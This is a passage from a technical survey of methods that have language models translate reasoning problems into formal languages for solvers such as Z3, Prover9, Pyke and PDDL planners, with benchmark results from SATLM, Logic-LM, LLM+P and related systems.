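The SAT engine treats each inequality as a statement that is true or false, and an arithmetic module checks whether the engine's choices can all hold at once. Suppose the engine makes both x > 0 and y > 0 true. This satisfies the logical structure of the formula, but two positive numbers can't have a negative sum, so the arithmetic module reports a conflict. The engine records that x and y can't both be positive and changes y > 0 to false. The constraints can then be satisfied, for example by x = 1 and y = -2. The arithmetic module can also prevent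 the conflict by deducing, once x > 0 is true, that y is not positive, before the engine picks a value for y > 0.

### Four versions of the seating puzzle

Ye and colleagues distinguish three signals the solver can return instead of an answer. ERROR means the formulas are invalid or the solver ran out of time. UNSAT means the constraints have no solution, and AMBIG means they have more than one. A Python interpreter running an ordinary program can report only the first kind.

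One correct and three faulty translations of the seating puzzle lead to these results:

| Translation | Seating plans that fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | Bob is in seat 2 |
| Clue about Dee's seat left out | 6 | AMBIG |
| "Next to" written as Cy = Dee + 1 | 0 | UNSAT |
| "Left of" reversed | 1 | Bob is in seat 1 (wrong) |

Without the last clue, Cy and Dee can take seats 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, in either order, and Ann and Bob take the other two. Bob is in seat 4 in four of the six plans and in seat 2 in the other two. A problem with several solutions can still have a single answer. If the question were whether Bob sits in seat 3, the answer would be no in all six plans, so the constraints would entail it even without the last clue.

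Writing "next to" as Cy = Dee + 1 puts Cy immediately to the right of Dee, and since Dee is in the last seat, no seating plan fits. The solver detects this mistake only because it conflicts with another clue. If the puzzle had put Dee in seat 1, Cy would have to sit immediately to the right, and the same faulty line would have given the correct answer.

With the clue reversed, the solver returns Bob 1, Ann 2, Cy 3 and Dee 4. It gives no warning because the constraints are consistent and have exactly one solution, as with the swapped prices of the pens and notebooks.

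Skaisgiris and colleagues' system for zebra puzzles relies on the same signals, with a different kind of solver. If the solver finds exactly one solution, the system accepts it as the answer. Otherwise, the model has to revise its translation. Several solutions indicate an error here because every puzzle in the set has exactly one. The system also compares the number of translated clues with the number in the puzzle, which would reveal a missing clue before the solver runs, but neither check would catch the reversed clue.

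### Results with a 2022 model

Ye and colleagues ran their main experiments on code-davinci-002, the same Codex model that PAL used. OpenAI no longer supports the model, so these results are historical, but the project's code repository, *SAT-LM*, provides stored outputs. The results are percentages of questions answered correctly, with a single answer per question. The three methods used the same example questions, with the solutions written in different formats.

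| Task | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | Imperative programs | SATLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-SYS (systems of equations) | 21.0 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 22.2 | 62.7 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| Algebra (textbook problems) | 45.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 77.5 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 22.0 | 23.5 | not tested | 35.0 |
| BoardgameQA (rules that can conflict) | 44.6 | 60.7 | not tested | 79.4 |
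| CLUTRR (family relations) | 41.2 | 40.8 | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| ProofWriter (facts and rules) | 76.6 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 99.7 |
| Colored objects | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 | 97.7 |

GSM-SYS is a set of 547 GSM8K questions that Ye and colleagues chose because the human solutions contained phrases such as "let x be". They checked a tenth of these, and 80 percent of that sample involved systems of equations. Programs did slightly worse than chain-of-thought on this set, so the model evidently wasn't held back by arithmetic errors. SATLM, which leaves Z3 to rearrange the equations, scored 26 points higher than programs.

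The comparison with the baselines seems fair. The original PAL and chain-of-thought prompts had little resembling these questions, so Ye and colleagues replaced one example in each prompt with one from GSM-SYS. This raised accuracy from 36.1 to 43.4 percent for PAL and from 35.7 to 46.5 percent for chain-of-thought.

SATLM scored 0.9 points lower than programs on ordinary GSM8K questions, a difference of about 12 questions out of 1,319. A question like the one about Olivia's bagels gives the quantities in the order a program needs them, so the specification and the program are almost the same and the solver has no planning to take over.

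The probabilities Codex assigned to its own output follow a similar pattern. They were higher for specifications than for programs on GSM-SYS and CLUTRR, but lower on GSM8K. Ye and colleagues take this as support for the idea that conditions are easier to write than procedures when a problem doesn't spell out the steps. The support is indirect, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong translation.

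CLUTRR gives the clearest example of what planning involves. In one example from the prompts, Teresa has a brother called Ellis, Ellis asks his grandmother Molly for a story, and Sandra is Teresa's mother. The question is how Molly is related to Sandra. An imperative program has to find the path from Molly to Ellis to Teresa to Sandra and list the relations in that order. A specification lists the same three relations in the order of the story and leaves the path to the solver. Stories in the prompts needed up to three steps, while test stories needed up to ten.

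SATLM scored 35.0 percent on the LSAT questions, up from 23.5 percent with chain-of-thought, which was hardly better than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. Three members of the team each wrote a chain-of-thought prompt, and all three prompts scored around 20 percent. When SATLM generated five answers per question and gave the most common one, its score rose to 37.4 percent, beating the previous record of 30.9. It still failed on more than 60 percent of the questions, although a solver did all the deduction.

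Ye and colleagues did not test imperative programs on the LSAT or BoardgameQA. They argue that Python has no built-in support for logical inference, and they saw no way to express a strategy such as proof by contradiction in a PAL program. But a short Python loop could check all 512 combinations of the nine treatments in the LSAT example, so the comparison is incomplete. It is unclear whether Codex would have written such loops reliably.

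SATLM's advantage over programs on GSM-SYS did not depend on the choice of examples. With three different sets, SATLM scored between 66.7 and 71.8 percent and programs between 37.1 and 43.4. SATLM also led with GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 63.4 to 51.2 percent. With the weaker code-davinci-001, SATLM and programs scored almost the same (16.5 and 15.5 percent), presumably because a model has to translate problems reasonably well before a solver can help.

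Much newer models show a similar effect of problem size. Skaisgiris and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on zebra puzzles. In plain text, it solved 99.4 percent of the smallest puzzles and 6.5 percent of the largest in the standard set. When it only translated the clues for a solver, with no chance to revise, the figures were 95.9 and 85.5 percent. The 4,096-token output limit probably hurt the plain-text results, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 91.7 percent of the whole set in plain text.

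### Declining to answer

A solver's failures are useful because they show which answers not to trust. When Z3 returned ERROR, UNSAT or AMBIG, SATLM gave no answer, which Ye and colleagues call abstaining. They then measured selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions a method answered. All figures below are percentages. For programs, "no answer" means that the code failed to run.

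| Task and method | Wrong answer | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-SYS, programs | 52.5 | 4.2 | 45.2 |
| GSM-SYS, SATLM | 20.6 | 10.0 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K, programs | 25.7 | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K, SATLM | 21.2 | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| CLUTRR, programs | 21.0 | 20.1 | 73.7 |
| CLUTRR, SATLM | 7.7 | 24.0 | 89.9 |

On GSM-SYS, more than half of the answers from programs were wrong, compared with fewer than a quarter of SATLM's. Abstaining explains only part of the difference, because SATLM also got many more questions right.

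The rejected specifications contain recognizable misreadings. In one question, a dog is 30 inches long overall, its tail is half as long as its body, and its head is one sixth as long as its body. Codex left out the body and made the tail and head add up to the whole dog, with the tail half of the total length and the head one sixth. Those lengths add up to only 20 inches, so the result was UNSAT. In another question, three numbers add up to 500. Codex defined a variable for their total but never set it to 500, so the total could take any value and the result was AMBIG.

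How often the solver exposes a misreading depends heavily on the kind of problem. The figures imply that SATLM abstained on about three quarters of the CLUTRR questions it failed to answer correctly, but on only a third of those in GSM-SYS and a quarter of those in GSM8K. On the rest, it gave wrong answers with no sign of an error. A likely reason is that CLUTRR's family stories often contain more facts than the answer requires, so a misread relation tends to contradict another fact. A word problem usually gives just enough conditions to fix the unknowns, so a misread price leads to a different solution without causing a contradiction.

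SATLM trailed programs slightly on GSM8K, but it scored 84.8 percent to their 82.4 when each method produced 40 solutions per question and gave the most common answer. Abstaining also explains this change. A sample that produces no answer does little harm if other samples produce one, and the answers SATLM did give were right more often than the programs' answers.

### Where a solver runs into difficulty

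No solver can settle every problem. Quantifiers, the formal counterparts of "every" and "some", are easy to handle when they range over a short list. If there are four people, "everyone has a seat" abbreviates four statements, one about each person. But when quantifiers range over unlimited collections, no method can always determine whether a formula has a solution. According to Microsoft's Z3 guide, Z3 still handles many such formulas, mostly by substituting specific terms that come up during the search, but without any guarantee of success.

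Arithmetic constraints become harder to solve when unknowns are multiplied together. Z3's developers rank the cases by theoretical difficulty in their lecture notes. Linear constraints over the real numbers can be solved efficiently. Restricting the unknowns to whole numbers makes the problem NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Allowing products of whole-number unknowns makes it undecidable, so no method can always give the right verdict. Polynomial equations over the real numbers remain decidable, and Bjørner and colleagues describe a separate engine in Z3 for them.

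Solvable problems can still take too long to solve. Fichte and colleagues note that SAT solvers may not answer within a reasonable time, and SATLM counts a time-out as an ERROR.

How long a search takes also depends on how the constraints are written, so stating the problem correctly may not be enough. Szeider notes that a correct constraint model can be very slow if it leaves out a symmetry, because the solver explores millions of equivalent arrangements. In one of his examples, which schedules golfers into groups over several weeks, a language model proposed an extra constraint that fixed each golfer's group in the second week. The solver then finished in 3 minutes on instances that it had failed to solve in 10 hours. Such a constraint can rule out valid solutions, so the original constraint model runs alongside the new one. SATLM's prompt shows the language model how to state a problem,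 but not how to state it so that the solver runs quickly.

First-order logic is also a poor fit for rules with exceptions. "Birds fly", "penguins don't fly" and "penguins are birds" make sense together in ordinary language, but as strict rules they contradict each other as soon as there is a penguin. Answer set programming is a form of logic programming designed for such cases, in which a rule can hold by default unless something overrides it. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compared SMT constraints with answer set programs, without giving the model any reference material. On BoardgameQA, where some rules take priority over others, models scored 60.1 percent with SMT and 82.1 percent with answer set programs. On another benchmark of default reasoning, SMT scored about 35 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. SMT did better than answer set programming on constraint puzzles.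 SATLM's 79.4 percent on BoardgameQA came with hand-written examples in the prompt, so a model can perhaps learn from examples to write the exceptions into the rules, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

Finally, some problems are easier to state as a procedure, such as those about events that unfold over time. In Python, `lollipops = lollipops - 8` records that Jason gave away eight lollipops. As a constraint, the same line requires a number to equal itself minus eight, which is impossible. The SATLM prompt therefore uses separate variables for the number of lollipops before and after the gift. In a longer story, the constraints need a new variable for every change, whereas a program can update the old one. Ye and colleagues expect SATLM to do less well when the wording already gives the steps, and suggest combining the two styles.

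## How do Logic-LM and similar systems choose a formal language and repair their translations?

SATLM sends every problem to Z3, and it gives no answer if the model's formulas contain an error. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a different formal language and solver for each of four kinds of logic problem. When a solver rejects the formulas, the system passes the error message back to the model, which tries to correct them.

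Every problem goes through three modules. The problem formulator is a language model that translates the problem into a formal language. Its prompt explains the language's grammar and contains one to five worked examples, with each formula next to the sentence it translates. The symbolic reasoner is the solver. The result interpreter turns the solver's output into an answer, using fixed rules where those are enough and a language model otherwise. For example, if the solver returns `{convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3}`, the interpreter has to identify the convertible as the oldest vehicle. A fourth module, the self-refiner, corrects faulty translations.

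### Four languages and four solvers

Pan and colleagues picked a formal language for each dataset in advance. The sentences below are their examples, and the formulas show each language's syntax.

| Language | Sentence | Formula | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | If the circuit is complete and has the light bulb, the bulb is glowing. | Complete(Circuit, True) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb, True) | Pyke |
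| First-order logic | A Czech person wrote a book in 1946. | ∃x ∃y (Czech(x) ∧ Book(y) ∧ Wrote(x, y, 1946)) | Prover9 |
| Constraint satisfaction | The blue book is to the right of the yellow book. | blue_book > yellow_book | python-constraint |
| SAT | Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios. | repairs(Xena, radios) ∧ Count(t ≠ Xena, repairs(t, radios)) = 3 | Z3 |

Logic programming describes a problem as facts and if-then rules. Pyke can chain forward, which means applying every rule whose conditions are met, adding the conclusions to the known facts and repeating. If the circuit is complete and has the bulb, the rule in the table adds the fact that the bulb is glowing, which other rules can then use. Pyke can also chain backward, starting from the query and looking for rules that would establish it.

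Prover9 works by resolution, which takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and joins whatever is left of them. In one problem that GPT-4 translated for Logic-LM, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. *Black Mirror* is a Netflix show that she does not download. The question is whether it is popular. Suppose it is. The first rule amounts to the clause "not popular or binge-watched", which together with "popular" leaves "binge-watched". The second rule gives "not binge-watched or downloaded", which together with "binge-watched" leaves "downloaded". This contradicts the last fact, so *Black Mirror* is not popular. If the prover can derive neither a statement nor its negation, the answer is "uncertain". LINC, another system from 2023, also pairs a language model with a first-order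 prover.

The python-constraint package takes variables, their possible values and the constraints on them, and searches for an assignment that satisfies the constraints. For SAT problems, Logic-LM uses SATLM's format.

### Results with GPT-4 and earlier models

Pan and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter consist of artificial facts and rules, LogicalDeduction asks for the order of a row of objects, and AR-LSAT collects analytical questions from the law school admission test. Experts wrote the questions in FOLIO, which use more natural language. These are the percentages for GPT-4, without any self-refinement:

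| Dataset | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | Logic-LM | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.4 percent over chain-of-thought. This figure averages relative gains across three models and five datasets, and relative gains look large when the starting accuracy is low. With gpt-3.5-turbo on AR-LSAT, for example, accuracy rose from 17.3 to 26.4 percent, a relative gain of 53 percent. The average gain over the same fifteen comparisons is about 7.3 percentage points, and for GPT-4 alone it is 4.9.

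GPT-4 did much better on PrOntoQA with chain-of-thought than with Logic-LM. All the formulas it wrote for Logic-LM ran, so nearly all of the lost accuracy must come from formulas that did not match the problem. Pan and colleagues also point out that chain-of-thought suits PrOntoQA and ProofWriter because it resembles forward chaining, which derives new facts from known ones one step at a time.

The executable rate in the last column is the share of translations that the solver could run. GPT-4 had little trouble with the artificial datasets, where the wording hardly varies, but its formulas ran on only 32.6 percent of the AR-LSAT questions. Logic-LM fell back on chain-of-thought for the rest. The solver got 60 percent of the questions it could run right, which accounts for about 20 of the 43 points in the table, and chain-of-thought accounts for the other 23.

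Pan and colleagues also sorted ProofWriter questions by the number of deductions they require. Logic-LM's lead over chain-of-thought was 7.1 percent on questions that need none and 39.4 percent on the deepest set, whose questions need up to five. These are probably relative gains too, since no model gained more than about 23 points on the deepest questions in the main results. The trend makes sense because a longer deduction is more work for a model reasoning in text but doesn't make individual sentences harder to translate.

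### Repairing formulas

When the solver returns an error, the self-refiner prompts the model with the faulty formulas, the error message and examples of common mistakes with their remedies. It repeats this until the formulas run or it reaches a limit. One invalid formula from GPT-4 was Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9, which has no quantifier for y and so doesn't specify whether it applies to some y or every y.

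Self-refinement raised the executable rate by 5 percentage points on average. The rate rose most for GPT-3.5 on FOLIO, from 66.7 to 84.3 percent. GPT-4's rate on AR-LSAT rose from 32.6 to 39.8 percent, but the accuracy of the formulas that ran fell slightly, from 60.0 to 58.8 percent. These figures imply that the repaired formulas gave the right answer about half the time. Over three rounds on FOLIO, the executable rate kept rising while accuracy levelled off. Pan and colleagues explain that an error message helps the model turn an invalid formula into a valid one, but doesn't show whether the formula represents the problem correctly.

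A repair can make a translation worse. In an example from *LOGIC-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024), the model's first translation of "No young person teaches" had a syntax error. The corrected formula ran, but it meant that all young people teach. LOGIC-LM++ includes the original problem in the repair prompt, then has a language model compare the old and new formulas and discard any repair that doesn't fit the problem better. With GPT-4, this raised accuracy on FOLIO from 78.9 to 84.8 percent, or 12 more questions out of 204. Discarding bad repairs hardly changed the executable rate, so its benefit came mainly from more faithful formulas. Accuracy did not improve on ProofWriter, or on FOLIO with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Kirtania and colleagues note that the method still fails when the first translation is completely wrong.

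Other systems vary the feedback they give the model. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a bare notice of a parsing error, the parser's exact message (for example, that it found "∧" where it expected an opening bracket), and a message with added warnings about constructs that often signal a mistake in meaning. *VERUS-LM* (2025) first has the model fix the syntax, then uses the solver to check whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, VERUS-LM asks for a revision, whereas SATLM declines to answer. This check would miss the reversed clue in the seating puzzle, because the constraints remain consistent.

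### Preventing syntax errors with a grammar

It is also possible to make syntax errors impossible from the start. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser follows the text as the model writes it and works out, before each token, the set M of tokens that could still lead to a valid formula. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(v) for t in M, where the sum runs over all tokens v in M

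If the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to an invalid token and 20 and 10 percent to two valid ones, excluding the invalid token and rescaling the rest gives the valid ones 67 and 33 percent.

Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, tried this on thirteen open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models translated FOLIO problems for Prover9 and arithmetic word problems for SymPy. The smallest models gained most. Without examples in the prompt, the share of Gemma 2 2B's FOLIO translations that ran rose from 7 to 60 percent, and its accuracy rose from 2 to 21 percent. Only about 35 percent of the translations that ran gave the right answer, though, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among FOLIO's three options. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 23 to 51 percent,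 and well over half of the translations that ran gave the right answer.

Some formulas that fit the grammar still fail to run, because a grammar of this kind can't ensure that a predicate always has the same number of arguments or that a variable has a definition. *AGDecode* (2026) uses an SMT solver to check whether an unfinished output can still satisfy rules about meaning as well as syntax. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) has the model build a syntax tree before any formula exists. The model classifies a sentence as a single relation, a quantified statement or a combination of statements, then classifies its parts the same way.

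Constraints can also hurt a capable model. With five examples in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 56 percent of the arithmetic problems without the grammar and 36 percent with it, although nearly all of its outputs ran either way. One reason is that the mask applies to one token at a time. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar forbids both. The allowed words are all unlikely, and the model picks "real" because it is slightly more likely than the others. It then has to write "real disaster", when "major success" would have been correct. Ideally, the method would compare the probabilities of all complete valid outputs, but there are usually far too many of them.

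A strict grammar may also leave the model no room to reason before it writes a formula. *CRANE* (2025) widens the grammar to allow reasoning steps as well as the final formal output. This improved accuracy by up to 10 points on FOLIO and on the same kind of arithmetic problems.

### Common and rare languages

Python is the easiest formal language for a model to write, because training data contains so much of it. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) calls the languages of Pyke, Prover9, MiniZinc and Z3 "under-resourced" and reports that small models often write them incorrectly. Newer models still have this problem. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 programs that three reasoning models wrote in Python, Z3 and PDDL. Of these, 209 failed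 to run, mostly because Qwen3.8-27B called Z3 methods that do not exist.

A smaller language also gives the model fewer ways to go wrong, and its solver does the search, which a model writing ordinary Python has to design itself. Amonkar and colleagues found that, on the same problems, models worked out more of the solution in their own reasoning when they had to write Python than when they had to write Z3 or PDDL.

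The notation matters as well. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four languages on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter with seven models and eight prompt styles. Two are the same first-order logic, one written in standard symbols and the other in the notation of the Python library NLTK, and Prover9 solves both. The other two are Pyke's rules and answer set programming. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

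| Language | All seven models | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyke | 45.8 | 20.8 | 77.3 |
| Answer set programming | 53.9 | 6.8 | 88.8 |
| First-order logic, NLTK notation | 60.4 | 54.9 | 80.3 |
| First-order logic, standard notation | 65.3 | 52.0 | 85.5 |

Beiser and colleagues used no fallback for programs that failed to run, so overall accuracy is the executable rate multiplied by the accuracy of the programs that ran. Answer set programs ran fairly often, but first-order formulas were more likely to be right when they ran. Many of the differences between scores are within the margin of error, including the difference between the two highest scores for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but the collapse of answer set programming with the small Llama model is too large to be noise.

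Answer set programming consists of rules with a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, as *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025), the longer version of the study, sets out. The rule about birds and penguins could look like this:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

In answer set programming, `not` makes exceptions easy to express. For example, a rule can state that X flies if X is a bird and nothing establishes that X is a penguin. The solver replaces X with each object in the problem and searches for a consistent set of conclusions. But FOLIO's statements need classical logic that standard logic programming can hardly encode, so Beiser and colleagues left that dataset out for both answer set programming and Pyke.

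### Planning with PDDL

A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a stack of five blocks and asked it to rearrange them. GPT-4 put block 3 on block 5 in its second step, then put block 2 on block 5 as well in its fourth, although only one block fits on top of another.

PDDL splits a planning problem into two files. The domain file describes the possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Picking a block up from another one could look like this:

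```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The problem file lists the objects, the starting position and the goal:

```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
(:init (arm-empty) (on b5 b3) (on b3 b4) (on b4 b2)
       (on b2 b1) (on-table b1) (clear b5))
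(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5) (on b4 b1)))
```

A classical planner such as Fast Downward then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken. In LLM+P, a human expert writes the domain file and GPT-4 writes only the problem file. On its first attempt at the five blocks, GPT-4 invented a predicate called `empty` and left out the fact that block 1 is on the table. After Liu and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve directly.

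They tested seven domains with 20 tasks each. The figures below are the percentages of tasks solved with the best possible plan, and the figures in brackets also count longer plans that work.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15 (30) | 90 |
| Grippers | 35 (50) | 95 (100) |
| Storage | 0 (25) | 85 |
| Barman | 0 | 20 (100) |
| Termes | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld | 15 | 10 (90) |
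| Floortile | 0 | 0 |

The figures for Barman and Tyreworld are low because the planner, Fast Downward, could not find the best plan within its time limit of 200 seconds. With a faster setting, it found a working plan for nearly every task. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain.

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, removed the need for a human-written domain file. Their system receives a description of the task and the names of the actions, and a language model has to work out the preconditions and effects. It works like a coding agent. It writes the files, checks them with a parser and a planner, has another model instance compare the plan with the original description, and decides for itself what to fix next. Laule and colleagues then ran the final plans in a simulator that the agent had no access to. These are the results on 106 problems with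 the model DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the plan check | 73 |
| PDDLCoder with file-editing tools only | 68 |
| PDDLCoder with a fixed sequence of steps | 60 |
| NL2Plan, the best earlier system that writes PDDL | 48 |
| Chain-of-thought | 79 |

Feedback from the parser and planner leads to only 5 more solved problems, while the plan check leads to 22 more. Most of those 22 are in a domain where a robot moves rings between pegs, and the model often leaves out the unstated rule that a ring can't move while another ring is on top of it. The files are still valid without that rule and the planner still finds a plan, so the model gets no error message. As with Logic-LM, a repair loop needs feedback on whether the translation has the right meaning to improve much further.

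Formal languages fare worse against chain-of-thought here than in the 2023 results. Chain-of-thought beat every earlier PDDL method, as well as PDDLCoder without its plan check. But chain-of-thought produced no working plan for problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test. Each configuration ran only once. PDDLCoder also depends heavily on the model, solving 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B and none with Llama 4 Scout, which rarely wrote valid PDDL.

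*Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025) found that revision with solver feedback helped medium-sized open models, but a Python wrapper around PDDL and a PDDL grammar did not. *TESS* (2026) describes most combinations of language models and planners as still limited to small, classical problems. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that comparing a model alone with a model plus a planner doesn't measure translation quality, because the planner does the searching in only one of them.

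### Choosing a solver for each problem

Logic-LM needs a person to choose the language for each dataset. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* that this choice can greatly affect accuracy. With GPT-4, accuracy on the LogicalDeduction puzzles was 90.0 percent using the SAT format and 42.0 percent using first-order logic. On ProofWriter, it was 63.8 percent using the SAT format and 95.5 percent using first-order logic.

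Only 32 percent of the first-order formulas for the ordering puzzles ran, but 89 percent of those gave the correct answer. The solver therefore solved about 28 percent of the puzzles. Overall accuracy was 42 percent, and the remaining 14 or so points match what random guessing would add on the puzzles whose formulas did not run.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 choose between first-order logic, logic programming and SAT for each problem, based on a short description of what each language is good at. On a mix of 300 problems from three datasets, this scored 96.0 percent, against 79.7 percent for the best single language. Most of the gain comes from recognizing the type of problem, since using the best language for each dataset would have scored almost 95 percent.

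Xu and colleagues built a fuller version of this idea. A language model splits the input into separate problems and labels each with a type of reasoning, and a router sends it to Pyke, Prover9, MiniZinc or Z3. A model then translates the problem for that solver. GPT-4o picked the expected solver 98 percent of the time. On a mix of four logic datasets and a dataset on matching patients to clinical trials, the system scored 92.1 percent. The best method without a solver, whose prompt also named the type of reasoning, scored 75.1 percent. With randomly assigned solvers, the system scored 29.0 percent. On FOLIO, it scored 69.1 percent, while plain prompting scored 76.0 percent, which fits the general difficulty of translating expert-written sentences into first-order logic.

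Some of the baselines look weak, so the 17-point lead may be overstated. GPT-4o scored 43.5 percent on ProofWriter with chain-of-thought, whereas the older GPT-4 scored 68.1 in Pan and colleagues' experiments, which included worked examples. When prompted for a direct answer, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 7.8 percent on PrOntoQA, where guessing would give 50. The model was probably better at the task than that, and the low score may come from how it formatted its answers.

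Xu and colleagues also put three random problems into one prompt and counted the result as correct only if all three answers were right. Chain-of-thought succeeded 27.3 percent of the time and their system 54.4 percent. They attribute chain-of-thought's low score to errors that build up across the sequence. But chain-of-thought solved 65.1 percent of single problems, so it would get three independent ones right 27.6 percent of the time. Answering them together therefore barely lowered its score. By the same calculation, the solver system should have reached 78 percent. The combined format lowered its score far more, perhaps because the system has to separate the problems before it can route them.

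The system did much worse with three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, solving between 8.0 and 26.2 percent of the mixed set, mostly because the models wrote invalid formulas. Two of them still chose the right solver more than 90 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples with translations by GPT-4o raised the range to between 41.0 and 59.6 percent, but only Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B then did better with solvers than it had by answering in plain text. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train models to work with a solver over several turns.

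## Does the gain come from writing code or from running it?

Most comparisons between chain-of-thought and programs change both the language of the reasoning steps and what does the arithmetic. If Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, a chain-of-thought might say that the bagels cost 15 dollars, which leaves 23 - 15 = 8. PAL's program expresses the same steps in Python, and the interpreter calculates the 15 and the 8 instead of the model. If PAL gets more questions right, Python may be a better language for reasoning, the interpreter may make fewer mistakes than the model, or both.

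The answer determines whether a model without an interpreter should reason in code. It should if writing code itself improves reasoning, but not if the gain comes only from running the code.

Separating the two takes a middle case, in which the model writes the program and then works out the result as well:

| Steps written in | Model works out the result | Interpreter or solver works out the result |
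|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | chain-of-thought | not possible |
| Code or formulas | the middle case | PAL, SATLM |

### Early tests with Codex

In 2022, Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program for each question and state the result itself, without running the code. They added the answer to the end of each example program in the prompt, so that a program about Shawn's toys ended with `ans = 9`. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0 to 23.2 percent, close to the 19.7 percent Codex reached without any steps.

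"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" concluded that PAL's benefit comes mainly from the interpreter. But the test gave the model a harder job than chain-of-thought does. A chain-of-thought contains the intermediate results, so the model can use the 15 it has already written when it subtracts. The program contains only `spent = bagel_count * price_per_bagel`, and the model has to get from there to 8 in one step. The low score shows that Codex could not reliably run programs without writing out intermediate results, but not how well it would have done if it had traced them line by line.

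In 2023, Ye and colleagues tested two versions of the middle case. Codex wrote SATLM's constraints as usual, then either stated the answer immediately or solved the constraints step by step in ordinary language. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer came about | GSM-SYS | GSM8K | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers at once | 21.0 | 22.2 | 41.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
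| Model writes constraints, then answers at once | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Model writes constraints, then solves them in text | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Model writes constraints, Z3 solves them | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

When the model answered from the constraints without writing out its working, they hardly helped, and its score of 23.7 percent on GSM8K was almost the same as in PAL's test. When it did write out its working, it beat chain-of-thought by 8 points on GSM-SYS and CLUTRR but only by half a point on GSM8K. Solving the constraints with Z3 added another 15 points on GSM-SYS, 19 on CLUTRR and 8.5 on GSM8K. So on GSM-SYS, about a third of SATLM's lead over chain-of-thought came from stating the problem formally, and the rest came from the solver.

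The 8-point gain may not come from the formal notation. A model that writes constraints has to state all the conditions before solving anything, whereas ordinary chain-of-thought mixes the two. Ye and colleagues describe the variant as a two-stage form of chain-of-thought. A prompt that told the model to list the conditions in plain English before solving might have done as well, but they did not try one.

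They also read 40 solutions that the model got wrong and Z3 got right. Faulty plans caused 72.5 percent of the errors on GSM-SYS, where the rest were miscalculations, but only 42.5 percent on GSM8K and 47.5 percent on CLUTRR. They describe most errors as planning errors, which is true only of GSM-SYS. A solver therefore helps with both planning and calculation, and the balance depends on the problems.

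### Planning and execution in later models

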